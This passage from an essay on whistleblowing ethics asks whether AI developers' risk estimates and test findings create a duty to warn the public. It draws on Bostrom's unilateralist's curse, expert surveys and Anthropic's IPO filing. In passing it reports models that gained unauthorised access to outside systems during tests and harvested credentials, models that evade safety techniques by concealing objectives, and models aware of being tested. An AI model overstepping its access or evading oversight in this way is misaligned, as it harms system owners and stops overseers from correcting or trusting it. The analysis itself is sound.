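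American courts have struggled with the same point. In *LaChance v. White* (1999), the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from US government employees who claim whistleblower protection, held that an employee who alleges gross mismanagement can't rely on others sharing his view. The test is what a disinterested observer would conclude from the evidence. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, had talked to a reporter about dangers to the public. An employment board refused her protection on the ground that her complaint was a policy disagreement on which reasonable people could differ. In *Chambers v. Department of Interior* (2008), the Federal Circuit held that the board had used the wrong standard for a disclosure about public safety. That seems right, because reasonable people differ about most dangers that haven't happened yet. However, this law only limits how the government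 may punish someone for speaking and doesn't oblige anyone to speak.

The philosopher Michael Davis thinks De George's kind of theory fits real whistleblowers badly. It presents them as preventing harm at a bearable sacrifice to themselves, but they usually suffer a great deal, seldom prevent anything, and often speak when there is no harm left to prevent. One of his examples is Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had argued against the launch and testified to the commission when it was too late to save the crew. Davis bases the duty on complicity instead. He argues that people ought to reveal their organisation's serious wrongdoing when silence would make them part of it. Defenders of the older theory reply that he has misread both it and the cases.

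Davis's approach handles a concealed disagreement well. If the dam's owner hides his chief engineer's estimate from the town, he wrongs the residents even if the dam is sound, and an engineer whose calculations support the published figure is helping him. She doesn't have to settle who is right about the dam. But complicity can't explain every duty to warn. If an owner listens carefully to a dissenter and honestly rejects her view, he may have done nothing wrong, and 10,000 people could still drown. A cleaner who finds the estimate in a bin isn't complicit in anything, yet he has much the same reason to tell someone as the hiker who notices a crack. For people like these, the duty to warn comes from the duty to prevent harm, and it is limited by how much they would suffer for speaking. Bouville (2008) argues in *Whistle-Blowing and Morality* that retaliation can be so dreadful that morality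 has to let people stay silent.

### The most alarmed insider

Suppose 20 honest engineers know about a dam that may be unsafe, and each decides alone whether to raise the alarm. Even if nearly all of them judge correctly that an alarm would do more harm than good, one who disagrees can still raise it. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. In their model, everyone is unselfish and unbiased, but each person estimates the value of an action with a random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is harmful by an amount equal to the standard deviation of those errors, each person has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it worthwhile. The chance that at least one person acts is then about 50% in a group of four and 97% in a group of 20.

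The curse also distorts what outsiders hear. If only the most alarmed of the hospital's five experts talks to a journalist, the public hears an estimate of 30%, when the group's median was 1%.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone. They can share their evidence, or set a higher bar for acting because a lone actor has probably overestimated the benefit. They can also defer to the group, for example by acting only if a majority would. Under that majority rule, which amounts to using the median estimate, nobody should raise the alarm about the hospital, because only two of the five experts put the risk above 2%.

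The curse also applies when any one person can block something useful. A warning that must pass through four managers, each with a 16% chance of wrongly stopping it, has only an even chance of arriving. That is closer to what happened at NASA, where the engineers' doubts didn't reach the top because Reinartz decided on his own, rather than by majority vote, not to pass them on. The principle of conformity counts against lone decisions like his as much as against leaks.

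The model also assumes that everyone who thinks a warning is worthwhile will give it. But insiders fear for their jobs, and many experts say that fear of blame makes them reluctant to warn even of dangers they believe in. Suppose these fears make each of five insiders hold back nine times out of ten, a rate invented for illustration. The table compares an alarm that would do harm with one that would do as much good.

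| | Nobody is afraid | Each holds back nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Someone raises the harmful alarm | 58% | 8% |
| Nobody raises the useful alarm | 0.01% | 64% |

Fear makes silence, rather than the curse, the main problem, and telling these five to be more cautious would make the silence worse. Bostrom and colleagues accept something like this. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them, and they grant that the curse may sometimes have offset other pressures towards conformity. They suspect those pressures are weaker in science now. They may be right about publishing a surprising result, which can make a career, but an engineer who embarrasses her employer over a 1 in 100 risk has much less to gain.

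Ellsberg's case also raises the question of who should get a vote. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the group might include everyone the action would affect, which for a dam means the town's residents. Residents can't vote on a danger they haven't heard of, so including them seems to require telling them about it first.

An insider can avoid most of the curse by reporting the range of expert opinion rather than only her own estimate. If she believes the dam has a 30% chance of failing, she can report that five people examined it, that two put the chance at 10% or more and three at 1% or less, and that she is the most worried of them. Her listeners then learn the full range of opinion, whichever expert speaks. Even if she is wrong about the dam, the report is accurate, and she has left the decision about evacuating to people who know what all five experts think.

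This doesn't work when the details themselves are dangerous. In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, scientists accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air, and most of them think it too risky to publish. One who disagrees mentions it at a conference, and soon everyone knows. If he thought the virus endangered people, he could have privately told a health regulator that it existed and that his colleagues disagreed about the risk, without revealing how to make it.

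## Do AI developers' own risk estimates already call for a warning?

AI developers are in much the same position as the dam's owner, because they are building something that may be dangerous and have evidence about it that outsiders can't see. Some of their own experts have also estimated the risk to be far higher than anyone would tolerate in a dam. Whether those estimates create a duty to warn depends on what they measure and what evidence supports them.

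### Forecasts, ratings and dangers nobody can rule out

Personal forecasts get the most attention. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and posted on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was right. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes him as writing, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." "It" seems to mean AI killing all humans, so this is a forecast of a specific event within a set period.

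The forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is less definite. The Axios article *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that he told the outlet in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) gives Amodei's figure as 10% to 25% and describes it as the probability that AI destroys humanity. But a pandemic that killed a million people would presumably also count as things going really badly. At a 25% chance, that would be 250,000 expected deaths, compared with 2 billion for extinction.

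Companies also give formal ratings to individual models. Häggström's *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) describes the first version of OpenAI's system, in which the company tested each model's abilities in four areas (hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and acting on its own), rated each from low to critical, and took the highest as the overall rating. In February 2026, Anthropic found that two of its models were too easy to misuse in some settings and that they had knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). According to hugobowne's summary in *Autonomy Threat Models*, one of Anthropic's tests for misalignment is whether a widely trusted system could plausibly act in ways that make a later global catastrophe much more likely.

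These ratings describe what one model can do, or whether some route to disaster is plausible, but not how probable a catastrophe is. A company could truthfully rate all its current models as fairly safe while its staff expect a later one to be lethal.

Sometimes a developer says only that it can't rule a danger out. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic technical education to make weapons of mass destruction. Similarly, OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, quoted by Häggström, concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources without human help, and called for further research. Such statements mostly describe the limits of testing. They are compatible with a chance of 1 in 3 or 1 in a billion, so they support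 a duty to investigate more strongly than a duty to raise an alarm.

### What 272 experts thought

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. The survey covered 24 risks, and each expert judged the severity only of those in their own field. They did this by dividing probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the years up to late 2030.

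The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments carry on as they are. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. If they take practical, cost-effective precautions instead, the experts put that risk at 12%, and still gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance.

These numbers are less alarming than they look because the study defined a catastrophe broadly. An outcome qualified if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy. Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion of damage and killed fewer than 2,000 people. The definition helps explain why the experts gave false information a 12.8% chance of causing a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues also warn that the figures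 summarise beliefs and aren't calibrated against real events. The figures are also means, so a few very worried experts can raise them, as one inspector raised the average for the hospital's dam.

Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures for a much worse harm. Saeri and colleagues cite estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for a catastrophe causing 800 million deaths by 2030. They also cite roughly 3% for human extinction from AI this century.

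| Whose estimate | Harm | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | things go "really, really badly" | no date | 25% |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | next decade | over 10% |
| Delphi panel, for dangerous capabilities | a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar | to late 2030 | 21.5% |
| Forecasting tournaments | 800 million deaths | to 2030 | 0.01% to 0.35% |
| Forecasting tournament | human extinction from AI | this century | about 3% |

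### The argument that developers must already warn

Someone who takes the higher figures seriously could argue as follows:

1. People whose evidence supports a large expected harm to others have a duty to warn them, if the warning would avert much more harm than it causes.
2. AI developers' evidence supports at least a 1% chance that AI will kill a large part of humanity within a few decades.
3. A warning would give governments and the public some chance of preventing this.
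4. The people in danger don't yet have the information that the warning would give them.

So AI developers have a duty to warn.

The argument doesn't depend on fanaticism. Hubinger's figure is at least ten times the 1% at which astronomers notify governments about an asteroid, and it is worrying even without counting 10⁵² future people. Suppose a public alarm about AI would be as bad as 1,000 deaths, perhaps because it delays new medicines, and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing an extinction that would otherwise happen. With 8 billion lives at stake, the alarm is justified if the risk of extinction is at least 1,000 / (0.0001 × 8 billion), or 1 in 800. That is 80 times lower than Hubinger's figure. The small probability in this calculation is the chance that the warning works. Ignoring it would mean ignoring a small change in a substantial risk, which leads to the circular trades that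 Tarsney described.

The third premise needs care, because people can't move away from AI as they can leave a valley, and can only protect themselves by changing what companies and governments do. A warning that frightens people but changes no policy averts no harm, so the duty is mainly to inform voters, lawmakers and regulators. There is some hope of this, since Axios reports that Senator Bernie Sanders called his colleagues to a briefing on AI's dangers soon after Coxon's post.

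Some people might accept the second premise and still think the risk worth taking. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would not halt AI development for an extinction risk below 2%, because humanity faces many other threats that AI might help with. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them.

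Even if Aaronson is right about the risk, his argument doesn't justify silence. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump a drawbridge as it opens, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks his passengers. Häggström doubts that eight billion people could each have a veto over AI, but he thinks the companies need democratic consent from voters who understand the danger. Voters can't give that consent if the people who understand the danger best keep their estimates to themselves.

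### Are the figures only guesses?

Hubinger did not derive the 10% figure from an equation, and there is no record of earlier superhuman AI systems to check it against. Häggström puts the present risk at a double-digit percentage, but says there are no reliable estimates of the probability that a new model will cause a catastrophe. Axios suggests that people inside an AI company can use "a 10% chance of doom" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

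There is good reason not to treat Hubinger's 10% risk estimate as a measurement. His conviction alone can't create a duty to warn. That duty depends on whether he has evidence of a hazard, comparable to a damp patch on a dam, rather than an unsupported claim.

The theoretical case is that a machine could far surpass people in the abilities needed to take over the world, that companies might build such a machine fairly soon, and that it could pursue goals very different from ours unless developers solve alignment first. Häggström considers the timing the most debatable part. There is also some empirical evidence. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One model used a password it had found to get administrator access,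 collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information.

An incident like that is less likely if developers have their models under control, so it meets the test that the stranger's letter failed. It is still a long way from extinction, and Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. The hazard seems to be a real possibility, but the evidence seems to support only a wide range of probabilities, perhaps from 0.1% to 30% (the ends of that range are also guesses).

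The 1 in 800 threshold for an alarm falls just inside this range, so if the lowest estimates are right, an alarm would do more harm than good. But if disclosing the evidence does only as much harm as one death and works as well as an alarm, its threshold is 1 in 800,000, well below the whole range. The lack of a good model therefore weakens the case for an alarm but barely affects the case for disclosure.

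People also need to know that the estimates are poor. Anthropic told investors that its models' awareness of being tested "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) reports. If a dam inspector's gauges might behave differently when she looked at them, she would have to tell the town about the problem regardless of the readings.

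Developers can also make forecasts that people can check sooner. Amodei warned in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). The forecast has a date, but "might be able to" and "unless" would let him explain away almost any result. His judgement would be easier to assess if he listed specific abilities and gave a probability for each.

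### One employee's view or the company's?

Hubinger wrote "personally", and a company isn't committed to everything its staff post, so it would be wrong to report that Anthropic puts the risk of extinction at 10%. The people who speak out may also not be typical of their colleagues. Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who publicly supported him, both lead safety teams. People who worry about AI are probably more likely to take such jobs, and the most worried are the most likely to post about it.

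On the other hand, Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and Coxon said that executives tone down their fears for the press. If they are right, the public is hearing a milder version of what the companies' leaders believe. Outsiders can't check either claim. A company could settle the question by anonymously surveying every employee on the probability of a clearly defined harm by a given date, and it could publish the distribution of answers. A company that never asks its employees what they think can't reasonably dismiss one who gives a warning.

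The objection also matters less than it seems to, because a company's duty depends on the evidence it has, not on whether a belief can be attributed to the company itself. If test results and incident reports support a substantial risk, Anthropic has to deal with them however worried its staff are. Anthropic has in any case moved towards adopting the concern. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* quotes the company's statement to investors that people have raised worries about existential risk "both within our organization" and outside it.

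### What if the lower figures are right?

If the most sceptical tournament figure is correct, and AI has a 0.01% chance of killing 800 million people by 2030, the expected death toll is 80,000. A warning with the same 1 in 10,000 chance of working would save 8 lives on average. That is far too few to justify an alarm that does as much harm as 1,000 deaths, but easily enough to justify a disclosure that does as much harm as one. If the chance of catastrophe were 0.35%, a warning would save 280 lives on average, and the conclusion would be the same.

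The 3% figure for extinction this century would also justify the alarm, since a warning would then save an expected 24,000 lives. But much of that risk may be decades away, and better evidence could arrive before anyone has to act on it. So Hubinger and the tournament forecasters disagree largely about how strongly and how soon to warn. To show that developers needn't even disclose their evidence, a sceptic would have to argue that the probability is less than an eighth of the tournaments' 0.01%, or that the warnings themselves do serious damage.

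### Does talk of doom sell AI?

Several critics argue that the warnings do damage. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the tobacco industry, which fought regulation by calling for more research into whether smoking was harmful. He argues that AI companies draw attention away from present harms by talking about future ones, and that this is more effective than the tobacco industry's approach.

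Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. In March 2023, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, which none of them observed. At the time, the European Union was negotiating its AI Act and politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the industry's language about extinction and then praised the industry's voluntary rules. Some months later she pushed to weaken the AI Act. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that the executives noticed how well the story worked than that they planned this together.

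Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, makes the related complaint that Anthropic has always focused too much on distant catastrophes and too little on the harm its products can do now, and that it has used a "veneer" of safety to market itself, according to AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. When Hubinger posted his forecast, Anthropic was weeks from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. Axios reports that many people took the post for either a blunder or "fear marketing".

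We can't tell from the seller's motive whether the product is dangerous. A dam owner who also sells flood insurance has a reason to frighten the town, but his dam may still be cracked. His motive does affect how much his warning should change the town's beliefs. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5% chance of serious danger, and that a company would talk of doom 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% if it weren't, because such talk is good for business. Hearing the warning should raise her estimate only to about 7%.

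The companies' failure to stop is weaker evidence of insincerity than Kayser-Bril suggests. Saeri and colleagues describe a collective-action problem in which a developer that slows down bears the lost business alone, while everyone shares the gain in safety. A frightened executive might therefore keep going because he expects his rivals to, though that doesn't excuse him.

Some of what insiders have disclosed would also be bad for marketing. Hubinger added that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligent AI and isn't clearly on track to have one. Coxon no longer worked there when he posted. Axios reports that dozens of people inside the companies have sounded increasingly scared over months of conversations, though it calls the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise".

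Critics are right that attention is limited, and that time spent on extinction may be taken from fraud or discrimination. Any decision about whether to warn should count this as a drawback. It weighs most heavily against vague talk of doom, which makes a product sound powerful and gives regulators nothing to work with. If a company publishes the tests its systems failed, regulators can act on the results, and the same tests may also reveal harms that are already happening. The marketing objection is therefore a good reason to demand detailed disclosures from developers instead of dramatic ones.

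### A warning to investors

Anthropic has since given a general warning in an unusual place, its share prospectus. Companies must file this document, which lists the risks to investors, before selling shares to the American public. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that Anthropic filed confidentially in June 2026. The press described a draft in late September, and the document became public on 26 October.

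In the filing, Anthropic cautions that advanced AI systems without enough safeguards and oversight could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse them or give them a high degree of autonomy. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that 93 of the filing's 335 pages cover risks. By Mills's figures, the risk section runs to nearly 70,000 words, compared with fewer than 16,000 in Meta's equivalent filing.

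That sentence gives no probability, and its meaning depends heavily on how much safeguarding is enough. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger to sound like a normal company. This is the opposite of the marketing complaint, and it suggests that a company's lawyers may see statements that attract attention on social media as a liability.

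The prospectus does give some of the grounds for concern. Besides the break-ins, Anthropic says its models do a growing share of its coding and safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. According to Nolan, it also says its models have become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Anthropic's warning that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

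However, a prospectus is written for people who might lose money. The State of AI, a commentary site, predicted that Anthropic's lawyers would describe catastrophe in terms of regulation, reputation and liability, and much of the text does. For example, Anthropic says that its models may develop faster than its safety measures, which "could adversely affect our business". thezvi points out that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone, so extinction hardly matters to an investor choosing between them.

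An investor who dislikes the risk can put her money elsewhere. Brian Mulberry, a market strategist, told Boston 25 News that clear disclosure lets people decide "if they want to participate". Everyone else is exposed to the hazard whether or not they buy shares, and they need different information, namely how likely the harm is, what would reduce it and whom to press for those changes.

### What developers still owe after a general warning

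A warning does good only by telling people something they don't already know or believe. Coxon's post had over 110 million views within days. After that, one more statement that AI might kill everyone would change few minds and could avert almost none of the harm. A developer therefore no longer has a duty to give that general warning, but it still has a duty to disclose information that only it has.

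| | A bare statement | A fuller disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | the risk isn't zero | the range of staff estimates, for a defined harm by a given date |
| Grounds | AI could be misused or act on its own | test results, incidents and what the tests could have missed |
| Dissent | some people inside are worried | how many, how senior they are and why their colleagues disagree |

Saying that "AI could pose existential risks" is like telling the town that dams sometimes fail. The statement is true whether the chance is 1 in 4 or 1 in a billion, and a government would respond very differently to each.

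Anthropic already publishes reports on the risks of its systems. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers these reports, what they may leave out and how outsiders review them. In one report of more than 100 pages, including a redacted appendix, Anthropic aims to evaluate how far its systems pose catastrophic risk. Some redaction is sensible, since a full account of how a model could help build a weapon might help someone build it. Outside reviewers who can see the redacted pages can tell the public whether they change the conclusion. But a long report can still leave out the figure people most want, which is the probability of catastrophe as estimated by the staff who know the systems best.

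Whether employees can supply such figures depends partly on what their employers allow. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024) is an open letter that 13 current and former employees of AI companies published in June 2024. They wrote that the companies held substantial private information about the risk levels of different kinds of harm, but had only weak obligations to share it with governments and none to share it with the public. They also wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped employees from disclosing it themselves. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

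Hilton and colleagues asked the companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to set up anonymous channels for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, and to support a culture of open criticism. They also asked the companies not to retaliate against people who make confidential information public after other processes have failed. In return, they accepted that employees should first use an adequate anonymous channel if one exists.

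The letter claims a right to warn, not a duty. The two are connected, because an employee who would lose her shares for speaking may be excused for staying silent. The company that threatened to take them can't use the same excuse, since it created the burden. In September 2026 Hubinger and Marks posted their fears under their own names while leading teams at Anthropic. This suggests that at least some insiders can now speak more freely, but it doesn't show that a junior employee could safely publish an unwelcome test result.

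### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must send the state separate summaries about models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

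The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. This sets a threshold for the harm but not for its probability. Whether a risk is "material" is a matter of judgement, much as it is when an American court decides what a company should have told its investors.

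New York's RAISE Act will impose broadly similar duties and give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk and to send their reports to the EU's AI Office. They can give those estimates in words instead of numbers, and they choose their own criteria for which risks are acceptable. The code requires them to publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce the risks. None of the three sets a probability at which a developer must warn the public.

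These laws also concern companies' assessments rather than their employees' forecasts. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to ask its staff how likely they think extinction is, or to publish the answers. It does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are made reasonably and in good faith. A company that published a reassuring figure while hiding its engineers' contrary estimates might break that rule, but a company that published no figure would be much less likely to.

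SB 53 also protects employees responsible for safety who report a "specific and substantial danger" to the authorities or through internal channels. This gives them some of what the 2024 letter asked for, but it doesn't give them a general right to tell the public. An employee with only a well-founded worry about models not yet built may also find it hard to show that the danger is specific. Anthropic (2026) has called on governments to oblige developers to disclose "results, risks, and incidents on an ongoing basis", and a developer that supports such a requirement can start disclosing these before it becomes law.
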